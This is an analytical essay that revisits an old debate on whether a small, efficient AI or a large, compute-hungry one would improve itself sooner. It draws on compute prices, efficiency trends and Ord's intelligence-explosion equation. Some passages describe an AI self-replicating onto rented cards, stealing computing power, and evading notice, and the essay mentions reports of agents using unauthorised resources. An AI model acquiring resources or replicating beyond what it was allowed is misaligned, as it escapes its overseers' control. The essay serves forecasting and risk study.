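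Renting a thousand cards at $2 an hour each costs about $17.5 million a year, and renting a million costs $17.5 billion. Epoch AI put the capital cost of the New Carlisle data centre at $35 billion when it had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 for each. Buying a million at that price would cost $50 billion, the same as OpenAI's whole compute budget for 2026.

The small AI might be able to pay for its own expansion. Suppose it does one person's work on one card, and customers pay $30 an hour for this work. An hour's earnings would then rent fifteen cards for an hour. It could keep the card it has, rent fourteen more, and run a copy of itself on each new one. It could keep multiplying as long as it found enough customers and cards.

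If the large AI literally needed all 1.74 million of OpenAI's H100-equivalents to do one person's work, it would cost about $3.5 million an hour to run and earn $30. Good suspected that a machine of merely human ability would be uneconomical, and this one certainly would be. Its owners might pay to run it for an hour or a week to see what it could do. But even if enough chips existed, they would be unlikely to buy it ten times as many machines unless they expected its ability to grow much faster than its costs.

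The small AI would eventually run short of customers and cards too. Anthropic's growth is some evidence of how fast an AI business can expand when demand is very high. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI puts this growth at about fourfold a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes ten years.

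A small customer could grow much faster at first, because someone with enough money can rent a thousand cards from cloud companies without building anything. Getting from a thousand to a million is harder, and would take five years at fourfold annual growth. At the beginning of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was tripling every quarter, which is equivalent to growing about 80-fold a year, but Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly can't last. If the small AI's compute nevertheless grew at that rate, getting from a thousand cards to a million would take a little over a year and a half. Goetz called acquiring computing power "trivial" for an AI built in a basement, but this seems right only for the first few orders of magnitude.

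Other buyers also want these cards. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceXAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, and part of its second, for up to $15 billion a year. A program that wanted a million cards would have to outbid companies like Anthropic, as well as Google's and Meta's own advertising businesses, which make a great deal of money by using large numbers of AI chips to choose what people see. The 12 to 16 million in the table is therefore an upper limit that no honest buyer could approach in the short term. Each further card would also cost more as a buyer's share of the market grew.

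The buyer would also find it hard to stay hidden. Five companies own most of the chips, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An unknown firm that went from one card to a hundred thousand would have to sign contracts with companies that closely watch demand for their machines. This would give outsiders some of the warning that Goetz expected only from a large organisation.

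Theft is harder to assess. Developers have reported AI agents using computing resources that nobody had given them, so an AI might not always pay for its computing power. But the most powerful chips are expensive and usually busy, so their owners would notice fairly soon if thousands of them stopped doing the work that customers had paid for. An AI that stole machines on a large scale would have to use them quickly or find owners who weren't monitoring them closely.

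A large organisation has better access to all the lawful routes because it has credit and existing contracts, and can build data centres. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The same source includes a study concluding that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading companies. OpenAI increased its computing power about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. This is more than the seven- to nine-fold headroom in the table, and was possible because the world's supply was also growing. The table's limit on the large AI therefore applies to the next few months. Over two years, the AI's computing power could grow well beyond that limit if its owners were willing to pay and chipmakers kept increasing production.

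The leading AI companies may not be able to keep quadrupling their compute for long. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once these companies use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling it after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even allowing for cheaper chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

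### Linking the machines

Goetz also noted that the connections inside Google's system were far better than those between other servers on the internet, let alone between hijacked home computers. A million cards scattered across the internet would therefore not be equivalent to a million in one building. How much this matters depends on what the AI uses them for.

Separate copies need very little connection to each other, because each can work on its own problem and send the others written reports. The model only has to fit on the machines at each location. An AI that needs the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 will not fit on most gaming cards, which have much less, so the millions of home computers may be no use to it even if they are fast enough.

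A single larger model is harder to spread across distant machines. Such a model might have a hundred layers of calculation, each needing the previous layer's result. If ten distant machines hold ten layers each, every token makes ten journeys. At 50 thousandths of a second per journey, this adds half a second, so a copy can generate at most two tokens per second. The machines can work on other copies' tokens meanwhile, so total output need not fall much. If each layer is too large for one machine and must also be divided, the machines have to exchange results at every layer. A hundred exchanges take five seconds per token, which is too slow for most purposes. Inside a data centre, each journey takes millionths of a second.

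Training across slow links is even harder. In the simplest method, every machine works out how it would change each parameter, and they all combine their results before taking the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, this means sending about 200 gigabytes per step. A fast data-centre link, carrying 400 gigabits per second, can do this in four seconds. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would need almost four and a half hours, and training takes many thousands of steps.

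Researchers have reduced the problem by letting distant groups of machines train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. If the groups combine results every 500 steps, the same home connection adds an average of about 32 seconds to each step instead of four and a half hours. This makes training across several well-connected data centres much more practical, but it helps less with home computers, each of which would still need enough memory to train the model. Companies still pay for ever larger single sites, which suggests that they do not consider scattered machines a full substitute.

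The limit on how large a single AI could grow may therefore be the largest group of closely linked machines. In May 2026 this was Meta's Prometheus data centre, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to pass it in July with 1.1 million, and by November Colossus 2 was the largest in the world. An AI that started on one H100 could in principle grow about a millionfold within Colossus 2, if someone gave it the whole site. An AI that already filled Colossus 2 would have to wait for a bigger data centre. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

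## Is it harder to make an AI need less computing power than to get it more?

The large AI has the longer path only if halving an AI's need for compute twenty times takes longer than doubling its compute twenty times. Goetz and the programmer from Google argued about this in the comments on *I know when the Singularity will occur*. The programmer thought it was difficult to scale a program up, to acquire the servers, and to get a program to run on fewer of them, and wrote, "Fooming is hard no matter how you do it." Goetz's argument depended on it being far harder to reduce an AI's need for compute than to get it more, and the programmer saw no obvious reason to believe that.

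Goetz answered that he knew reducing the need was harder. He wrote that every major website scales up all the time, using general methods that Google already had, but that making a program need much less computing power would take "radically new application-specific algorithms". He added that improvements in the order of complexity come along "every 10 years or so", and that researchers can publish papers about them but not about adding servers.

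An algorithm's order of complexity describes how fast the number of steps grows as the problem gets bigger. Sorting n names by comparing each one with every other takes about n² steps, while a good sorting method takes about n × log₂ n. For a million names, that is a trillion steps versus 20 million, so the better method is 50,000 times faster, and its advantage keeps growing with the list. A programmer can also make each step use less computation without changing the order of complexity, which saves the same fraction on a list of any length.

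Goetz's reply only partly meets the objection, because the programmer had listed scaling a program and acquiring servers as separate difficulties, and Goetz dealt only with the first. Websites also scale easily because different machines can serve different visitors, which applies to separate copies of an AI but not to one large mind. And reducing the computing power an AI needs doesn't require a better order of complexity. Twenty halvings reduce it by a factor of about a million, whether they come from cleaner training data or from a theorem.

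Doubling the small AI's hardware takes one extra machine the first time and about half a million the twentieth time. An idea that halves an AI's computing needs applies to every machine at once and takes almost no effort to copy, but nobody knows how much harder the twentieth such idea is to find than the first.

### How developers make models cheaper

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text, and running it takes about 2N operations per token. Reaching the same ability with fewer parameters therefore reduces the computation needed for both, while reaching it with less text reduces only the computation needed for training.

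Better architectures and training methods can reduce the computing power an AI needs. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. Developers later discovered that they had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. A smaller model trained on more text could be just as capable while using less compute both to train and to run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that these two changes could account for most of the gain in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023, though mainly in large training runs. Developers now also filter their training text heavily and add text that other AI models have written for the purpose, so a model learns more from each token.

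Distillation means training a small model on a large one's outputs. The small model takes less compute to run. It also takes less to train, but only because somebody has already trained the large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters, and took 3% as much compute to train.

Lower-precision arithmetic mostly reduces the computing power needed to run a model, not to train it. Developers commonly train a model with 16 bits for each parameter, and can then round the parameters to 4 bits, which cuts the memory they need to about a quarter. Chips with circuits for 4-bit numbers also calculate faster with them. Some developers also lower the precision during training, but usually by less. Further savings are limited, because rounding from 4 bits to 1 would save only another factor of four.

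The last method is to use only part of the model at a time. A "mixture of experts" model divides many of its parameters into groups and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, so it does about one eighteenth of the calculation of a model that used them all. This reduces the compute needed for both training and running the model, but not the memory, since the machines must still hold every parameter. Epoch AI noted, when studying which models fit on gaming cards, that mixture of experts models do better than ordinary ones with the same number of active parameters but worse than ordinary ones with the same total number.

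### How far can a model shrink?

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, compares the models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
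| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model needs about a twentieth of R1's memory but nearly as much calculation per token. The smallest model needs about a twenty-fifth of R1's calculation per token and still solves most of the MATH problems, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. How far a model can shrink therefore depends on which abilities its owner wants to keep.

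Ho thinks distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but he'd be "pretty surprised" if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. OpenAI's "mini" models, a more successful example, may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. The mini models are often worse at recalling facts, as expected given that they have less room to store them.

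### The falling cost of training

Researchers can measure the combined effect of all these methods on training by choosing a level of ability, finding the models that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and calculating how fast the requirement falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, applied this method to many levels of ability and averaged the results, using weights its author chose by judgement. On that average, the compute needed to reach a given level fell about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months.

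The method can give badly wrong estimates, because each line passes through only a few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns of this with an example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year. The paper's direct observations ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a central estimate of tenfold. A statistical model relating compute, ability and release date gave sixfold.

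Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold. In February 2026, Ho collected the main estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and 50-fold, though he said his guess might change from day to day. He also admitted a weakness in his earlier work, which assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. A critic had shown that without this assumption the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

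Distillation also makes efficiency gains look larger than they are. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model and leave out the compute its teacher required. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very rapid progress, so distillation can't fully explain it.

### The falling cost of running

Goetz's large AI has already been trained, and its difficulty is the amount of compute it needs to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on this. It multiplies the lowest prices that providers charged for each model between April 2024 and October 2025 by the number of tokens the model used to complete a test. The price per token alone would be misleading, because a reasoning model can cost less per token and still cost more per answer.

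The lowest price of a model that reaches a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because chips got cheaper and companies undercut one another. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking separately at open-weight models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. This left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

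The average combines very different rates for strong and weak models. On GPQA, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. This is probably because the first model to reach a new level is wasteful, and developers can quickly repeat savings they have already made in older kinds of model. If so, the large AI's first few halvings of its computing needs would come much faster than its last.

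There is less evidence about software work, the kind that matters most for self-improvement. Gundlach and colleagues had 138 prices covering 93 models for GPQA, but only 21 prices for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Their margin of error for SWE-bench Verified was wide enough to include no progress.

Developers haven't used less compute as models have become cheaper to run. Over the same period, the average cost of running these tests stayed level or rose, because developers built larger models and had them reason for longer. This fits Goetz's expectation that people use about as much computing power as they can afford.

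### From a data centre to a gaming card

Frontier abilities have been reaching home computers quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI compared the world's best models with the best open models that fit on one RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500. The card can hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with some memory left for the text being processed. These open models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

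Google's Gemma 2 27B scored slightly higher on two measures than the June 2023 version of GPT-4, released a year earlier, with an estimated 67 times fewer parameters. Gemma has 27 billion parameters, while Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion, an outside estimate. Gemma scored 36% on GPQA and had an LM Arena rating of 1,286, compared with 31% and 1,275 for GPT-4. The amount of calculation per token probably fell by less than the number of parameters, because GPT-4 is thought to be a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

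Small models can also look better on one test than they are in general. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA in 2025, almost the same as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is five times larger. But on MMLU-Pro, a test covering more subjects, it scored 52% and the OpenAI model scored 74%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the measured lag.

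Part of the lag comes from the gap between open and closed models, regardless of size. In early 2026, the best open models of any size were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to a later Epoch AI comparison. Shrinking a model to fit on one card may therefore take less time than the 6-to-12-month lag, at least for a company that already has the large model.

### A factor of a million

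If the compute an AI needs falls by a factor of r each year, the time to a millionfold reduction is

T = 6 ÷ log₁₀ r

At threefold a year, for example, log₁₀ 3 is 0.477, and T is 12.6 years.

| What falls | Source | Factor per year | Years to a factor of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running, lowest GPQA scores | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.7 | 26 |
| Running, algorithms only | Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 12.6 |
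| Price of running, overall | Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10 | 6–8.6 |
| Price of running, highest GPQA scores | Gundlach and colleagues | 31 | 4 |
| Training compute, statistical model | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 7.7 |
| Training compute, Ho's best guess | Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | 6 (3.5–20) |
| Training compute, high estimate | MIRI | 60 | 3.4 |
| Parameters, GPT-4 to Gemma 2 27B | Epoch AI | 67 | 3.3 |

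Getting a million times more hardware would take ten years if the small AI's compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, or about five if it could rent the first thousand cards at once. The most relevant estimate for reduction, 12.6 years, is longer than either, but not by enough to make reduction "far more difficult". Several of the other estimates for reduction are shorter than ten years, so on these numbers the programmer from Google was right to be doubtful.

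But none of these rates is safe to extend to a factor of a million. Gundlach and colleagues measured prices over a year and a half, and a threefold reduction each year comes to about fivefold over that period. A longer study of training efficiency, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites, found a total gain of about 22,000-fold. That gain takes nearly ten years at the pace the study measured, and is still about 45 times short of a million.

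Ho questions the faster rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. He finds that hard to believe because the two designs don't look very different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data, and some from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. An AI trying to shrink would benefit less from those changes.

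Several of the known methods can also be used only once. Reducing numerical precision from 16 bits to 4 saves a factor of about four. Using only a small part of the model for each token, as DeepSeek-R1 does, saves a factor of about eighteen. If distillation saves another factor of ten, which is generous, the three together would save a factor of about 720, though in practice they would overlap and save less. Most leading models already use some of these methods, so a new AI might start with part of the saving already made.

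A millionfold reduction may nevertheless be possible for the AI that Goetz described. A common rough estimate of the human brain's computing power is 10¹⁵ operations per second, about what one H100 can do, though the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction. If it is roughly right, an AI that needs a million H100s to think like one person uses about a million times more compute than necessary. The brain shows only that a more efficient design exists, and people have not worked out how to copy it.

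### A test from mathematics

Goetz's remark about orders of complexity can be tested on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training and running language models. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the method taught in schools needs n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. By splitting each large matrix into four smaller ones, and splitting those again in the same way, he reduced the total to about n^2.81. Mathematicians call the lowest power of n that any method can reach the exponent of matrix multiplication.

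The next improvement came in 1978, and several more had lowered the exponent to about 2.376 by 1987, a much faster pace than Goetz's one step every ten years or so. Progress then almost stopped. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall called the later improvements "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". By early autumn 2026 the best result was 2.371.

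An AI then changed this within weeks. In late September 2026, OpenAI reported a machine-generated proof that the exponent was below 2.258, and on 2 October it released another that lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. Other researchers soon reproduced the result. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the proof and gives an algorithm, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs another. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better than 9/4, and formalised the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the argument. If some method did beat 9/4, using it repeatedly could shrink certain networks of calculations below the size that a separate theorem allows.

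Goetz's ten years was therefore too long for the decade before 1987 and too short for the almost forty years after it, when people made hardly any progress. It may be much too long for an AI. The step from 2.371 to 2.25 is nearly thirty times as large as all the progress between 1987 and 2026. Goetz also thought an AI would have to be cleverer in general than the best human designers before it could find better algorithms. The step counts against that view too, since an AI can be far better than people at one kind of mathematics without being better at everything.

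The improvement makes no difference to the computing power needed to run an AI. If n is 10,000, a realistic size for the tables in a large language model, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 divides the number of operations by 10,000^0.121, or about three. That ignores the constant factor by which each method multiplies its count, and the new method's constant is enormous. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", a term for methods that would be faster only on problems far larger than anyone will ever have. Even ignoring the constants, a tenfold saving would require tables with about 180 million rows and columns. Each table would hold about 4,000 times as many numbers as a model with 8 trillion parameters.

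The November proof also limits how much better methods could save. By OpenAI's bound, multiplying two tables of size n takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the school method, so even a perfect algorithm could save at most a factor of 2,000 at this size. But the limit applies to exact multiplication of whole tables, which an AI can often avoid by rounding the numbers, skipping parts of the table, or using a smaller one.

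A practical speed-up from the same autumn depended on the hardware instead. Researchers at ETH Zurich replaced one large, very precise multiplication with dozens of smaller ones, and ran them on the part of an Nvidia B300 chip that handles 4-bit numbers. Although this took much more arithmetic, it was up to 83 times faster than the chip's own high-precision routine, according to GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision by up to 83×* (2026). Language models gain little from it because they rarely need such high precision, but it shows why an algorithm's order of complexity is a poor guide to how much faster a program can get.

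### Large first, small afterwards

Algorithms with a better order of complexity that helps in practice are rare, as Goetz thought, but most of the savings in AI have come from other methods. Cleaning training data, rounding parameters and distilling large models are now ordinary engineering, much as adding servers was at Google in 2013, though they still take skilled people and a lot of testing. Getting more computing power is also routine only for someone who can pay for it.

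The success of distillation also makes Goetz's small AI look less typical. He imagined programmers who found far better algorithms than a giant company's and so never needed its machines. In practice, developers usually reach a new level of ability with a large model, and smaller models match it some months later, often because they were trained on the large model's answers. Distillation reduces the computing power needed to reach an ability that a larger model already has, but it doesn't help a developer reach a new ability first.

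A newer model does not always take more compute to train. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. But a leading model may still depend partly on a larger one. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

How hard it would be to reduce the computing power a large organisation's AI needs therefore depends on how much it needs to begin with. If one copy needs about a hundred H100s, as in the estimate for a present-day model, fitting it onto one card takes a hundredfold reduction. That would take about four years at threefold a year, or two at tenfold, and a model 67 times smaller than GPT-4 matched its scores within a year. If the AI needs a million cards, the familiar methods might cut that by a factor of several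 hundred. Its builders, or the AI itself, would then have to find a further reduction of more than a thousandfold, which would probably require the radically new algorithms that Goetz had in mind.

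## Which AI would improve itself sooner, and counted from when?

The algorithms that would shrink a million-machine AI to one machine are the same ones that would let a few programmers build a small AI. In the strongest reply in the comments on *I know when the Singularity will occur*, the programmer from Google drew on this to argue that even if a small AI has the easier path, somebody has to invent it, and an organisation with a working large AI seems most likely to do so. It would know first-hand how one AI works, and would have a great deal of computing power and a team of Google's researchers. The programmer therefore expected a large AI to make the intelligence explosion happen sooner, even if it improved itself more slowly than a small one could.

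Goetz agreed about the date, but said there would be "more advance warning, at least to someone". He also repeated his answer that the first AI would be only about as clever as a person.

That answers the programmer's earlier suggestion that a large AI might have insights beyond human reach, but not the rest of the argument. Even if the AI adds little to its builders' work, those specialists are still there. They have just built the only working AI in the world, and they can switch it off whenever they want its million servers for something else.

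### Counting from today

Goetz counts time from the day each AI first works. Anyone who wants to know when an explosion might come, or who is likely to start it, has to count from the same date for both AIs.

Suppose the large AI starts work today and needs a million machines to do one person's work. Suppose also that the efficiency of the best known methods grows threefold a year, which is roughly what Gundlach and colleagues found for the cost of running models. A project with C machines can then have an AI of human ability after t years, where

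t = log₃(1,000,000 ÷ C)

| Machines the project has | Years until its AI does one person's work | Work the owner of a million machines can get by then (persons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 4.2 | 100 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 1,000,000 |

On the day the desktop first does one person's work, the company can use the same methods on its original machines to do the work of a million people. It will probably have many more machines by then. According to Epoch AI (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That can hardly continue for another twelve years, but even if the company's compute only doubled every year, it would grow about 6,000-fold.

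Counted from each AI's first day, the large AI is behind by T_reduce − T_acquire, the time it takes to become a million times more efficient minus the time the small AI takes to get a million machines. But the small AI's first day comes T_reduce later, because its builders have to wait for the same million-fold gain. Counted from today, therefore,

delay of the large AI = (T_reduce − T_acquire) − T_reduce = −T_acquire

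The delay is negative, so the large AI is ahead by however long the small one takes to get its machines. T_reduce cancels out if both projects depend on the same progress in making an AI need less computing power. Goetz and the programmer argued at length about how hard that is, but the answer doesn't affect which project is ahead. If it is harder, the large AI takes longer to improve and the small one arrives later.

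Goetz's comparison still makes sense if it is between two possible worlds. If no large organisation builds a human-level AI during those 12.6 years, a small one will build the first, and that AI will have an enormous hardware overhang. Shulman and Sandberg draw the same contrast between an early, gentle explosion and a late, sharp one.

A ban on superintelligence could let a small project cross the threshold first, if it stopped the large companies while algorithms kept improving. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a researcher at Oxford, supports a moratorium on superintelligence. The interview's summary lists ways that a moratorium could backfire, such as letting compute accumulate or leaving many groups just below the threshold, ready to race when it ended. One remedy Ord considers is to restrict the few companies that make chipmaking equipment,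 which would keep the stock of compute from growing.

The wait between large and small is much shorter for present-day models, probably less than a year according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Even a lead of a few months could matter because, as Ord points out, a laboratory a year behind stays a year behind only while progress is steady. If progress accelerates sharply, the same year could be worth many years of ordinary progress.

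### A method that the large organisation lacks

The table assumes everybody has the same methods. Another commenter on Goetz's post thought that the hard part of AI was the algorithm, and that Google's supercomputers would mainly help someone who already had it, by letting an AI take off perhaps "in a day instead of a month". If that is right, a few programmers with the right idea could be first with only a desktop.

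Suppose the small organisation finds a method m times better than anything else in use. Its AI then works on one machine as soon as ordinary methods reach an efficiency of 1/m. If m is 1,000, this happens after 6.3 years instead of 12.6. By then the company's AI does the work of 1,000 people, so the small AI needs a thousand machines to match it, which rent for about $17.5 million a year. If m is only 10, the small AI arrives after about 10.5 years and needs 100,000 machines to catch up. If m is a million, as in the original comparison, the two AIs start on the same day and do the same amount of work.

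The small project's lead lasts only until the company learns its method. In the example where m is 1,000, the company's AI would go from doing the work of 1,000 people to that of a million if its owners learnt how the small one worked. The programmers could choose not to publish their method, but if they sold their AI's work to pay for machines, the low price would reveal that a better method existed.

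Followers in AI have usually caught up within months. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, was as capable as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. This lag is weak evidence about how long a small group could keep a secret, since leading companies publish some of their research and let anyone query their models. It is relevant to theft, though, because a small group's AI that could break into computers only as well as the best models of half a year ago would face defenders with access to better ones.

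### Warning for whom?

Goetz's claim about warning is right if one measures from the first working AI. The owners of a million-machine AI would have 6.3 years before it did the work of a thousand people, if its output tripled each year. The owners of a small AI would have only a week if it got a thousand machines in that time.

Counting from today, people have longer to prepare for the small AI than for the large one, because the small AI's explosion starts 12.6 years from now at the earliest. But they may not use those years well if they see no sign that the explosion is coming. A large AI would give them a clearer reason to act.

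That reason might be clear only inside the company. Ord mentions that people first encountered cars and guns in weaker versions, so they could learn from manageable harms. If self-improvement packed five years of progress into one, society could miss the smaller failures that would otherwise lead to regulation or better safety work. A company might watch its AI improve for years and release only the last version, and the public would then get no more warning than it would from an AI running on a desktop computer.

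Governments could require leading laboratories to report how long each round of improvement takes, as Ord suggests. Such a rule could work for a company that regulators already know about, but it would do nothing about a few programmers who had told nobody what they were building.

### An equation for self-improvement

So far efficiency has grown at a fixed rate, whatever the AIs do. But a more efficient AI can do more research, which makes it more efficient still. Toby Ord wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published in August 2026, to study the mathematics of this loop. He starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how ideas accumulate:

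Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For an AI that does its own research, the labour L is compute times efficiency, C × A. Putting that into the equation gives

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- A is efficiency, and Ȧ (read "A dot") is how fast it is rising.
- C is the compute that the AI uses for research. Ord holds it constant, on the assumption that compute grows much more slowly than efficiency.
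- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ is the power, at most 1, that allows for researchers duplicating one another's work.
- β allows for good ideas getting harder to find once people have found the easy ones, and is greater than 0. The larger β is, the faster they get harder to find.

The whole power of A, 1 + λ − β, is usually called r. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. If r is below 1, the percentage falls as the AI improves. If r is above 1, the percentage rises, and in the equation A becomes infinite after a finite time:

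t* = A₀^(1−r) ÷ ((r − 1) δ C^λ)

Here A₀ is the starting efficiency. Ord isn't sure whether anyone in the field thinks a real AI would reach infinity, but t* gives an end point for comparing two AIs.

### The small AI and the large AI in the equation

This illustration uses Ord's equation, but his paper doesn't compare a small AI with a large one. Both AIs start with C × A = 1, which represents one person's work. Setting λ to 0.5 and β to 0.3 makes r 1.2.

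These values imply that efficiency has to double five times before its growth rate doubles, since 2^(5 × 0.2) = 2. Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also gives a central estimate of very roughly five, but says the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

For the small AI, C and A₀ are both 1, so

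t* = 1 ÷ (0.2 × δ) = 5/δ

For the large AI, C is 1,000,000 and A₀ is 0.000001. A₀^(−0.2) is then about 15.8 and C^0.5 is 1,000, so

t* = 15.8 ÷ (0.2 × δ × 1,000) = 0.079/δ

The small AI therefore takes about 63 times as long on its one machine as the large AI does on its million machines. The result changes if the small AI gets more machines on its first day.

| | Compute (machines) | Efficiency at the start | Work at the start (persons) | Time to the finishing line (large AI = 1) |
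|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 |
| Small AI on its own machine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 63 |
| Small AI with 1,000 machines | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Small AI with 4,000 machines | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | about 1 |
| Small AI with 1,000,000 machines | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | about 1/16 |

Both AIs begin with one person's work, but the large AI is much faster because of β. The programmers have already used up the ideas that make an AI a million times more efficient, and the next ones are harder. The large AI still has all the easier ideas ahead of it, so its efficiency grows faster by a factor of 1,000,000^β, or about 63. λ has no effect on that ratio.

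Once the small AI has a million machines, its efficient design is purely an advantage. The large AI spends about 94% of its time reaching the efficiency that the small one had at the start. Neither has an advantage when the small AI multiplies its compute by 1,000,000^(β/λ), which is just under 4,000.

That is far less than the million-fold increase in Goetz's story, and people can buy it. Renting 4,000 H100s would cost about $70 million a year, which an investor might well pay after seeing a desktop do a person's job. With about 16,000, the small AI would need half as long as the large one. Goetz's claim that the small AI has the easier path therefore holds up quite well under the equation, provided that both AIs start on the same day and the small one gets its machines quickly.

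The table counts only research time, so how quickly the small AI can get more machines also matters. Suppose the large AI takes a year. With a million machines, the small one needs 23 days, so if it makes no progress while it waits, it must get them within a little over eleven months to finish first. Growing from a thousand machines to a million would take longer than that, even at the rate of Anthropic's best quarter.

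The break-even point also depends heavily on β. With λ still at 0.5, it would be 16 machines if β were 0.1 and about 63,000 if β were 0.4. Nobody has measured β precisely enough to choose between these figures.

The equation might also be wrong for a small project with a radically new method. It assumes that improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises, whatever the method, and it puts the programmers a million times further along than the company. If their method is different enough, their next improvements may be as easy to find as the company's. Both AIs would then improve equally fast on their own machines, and every extra machine would put the small project's AI further ahead.

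Human researchers add to the company's advantage. Ord notes that defining labour as C × A leaves them out. Suppose a thousand specialists work alongside the large AI and five programmers alongside the small one, and each AI does one person's work. The company then has 1,001 researchers and the small group has six. With λ at 0.5, the larger research staff multiplies the company's advantage by 13, so its AI's efficiency at first grows about 800 times as fast as the small one's, instead of 63 times. The staff matter less as the AIs come to do most of the work.

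### Speed and acceleration

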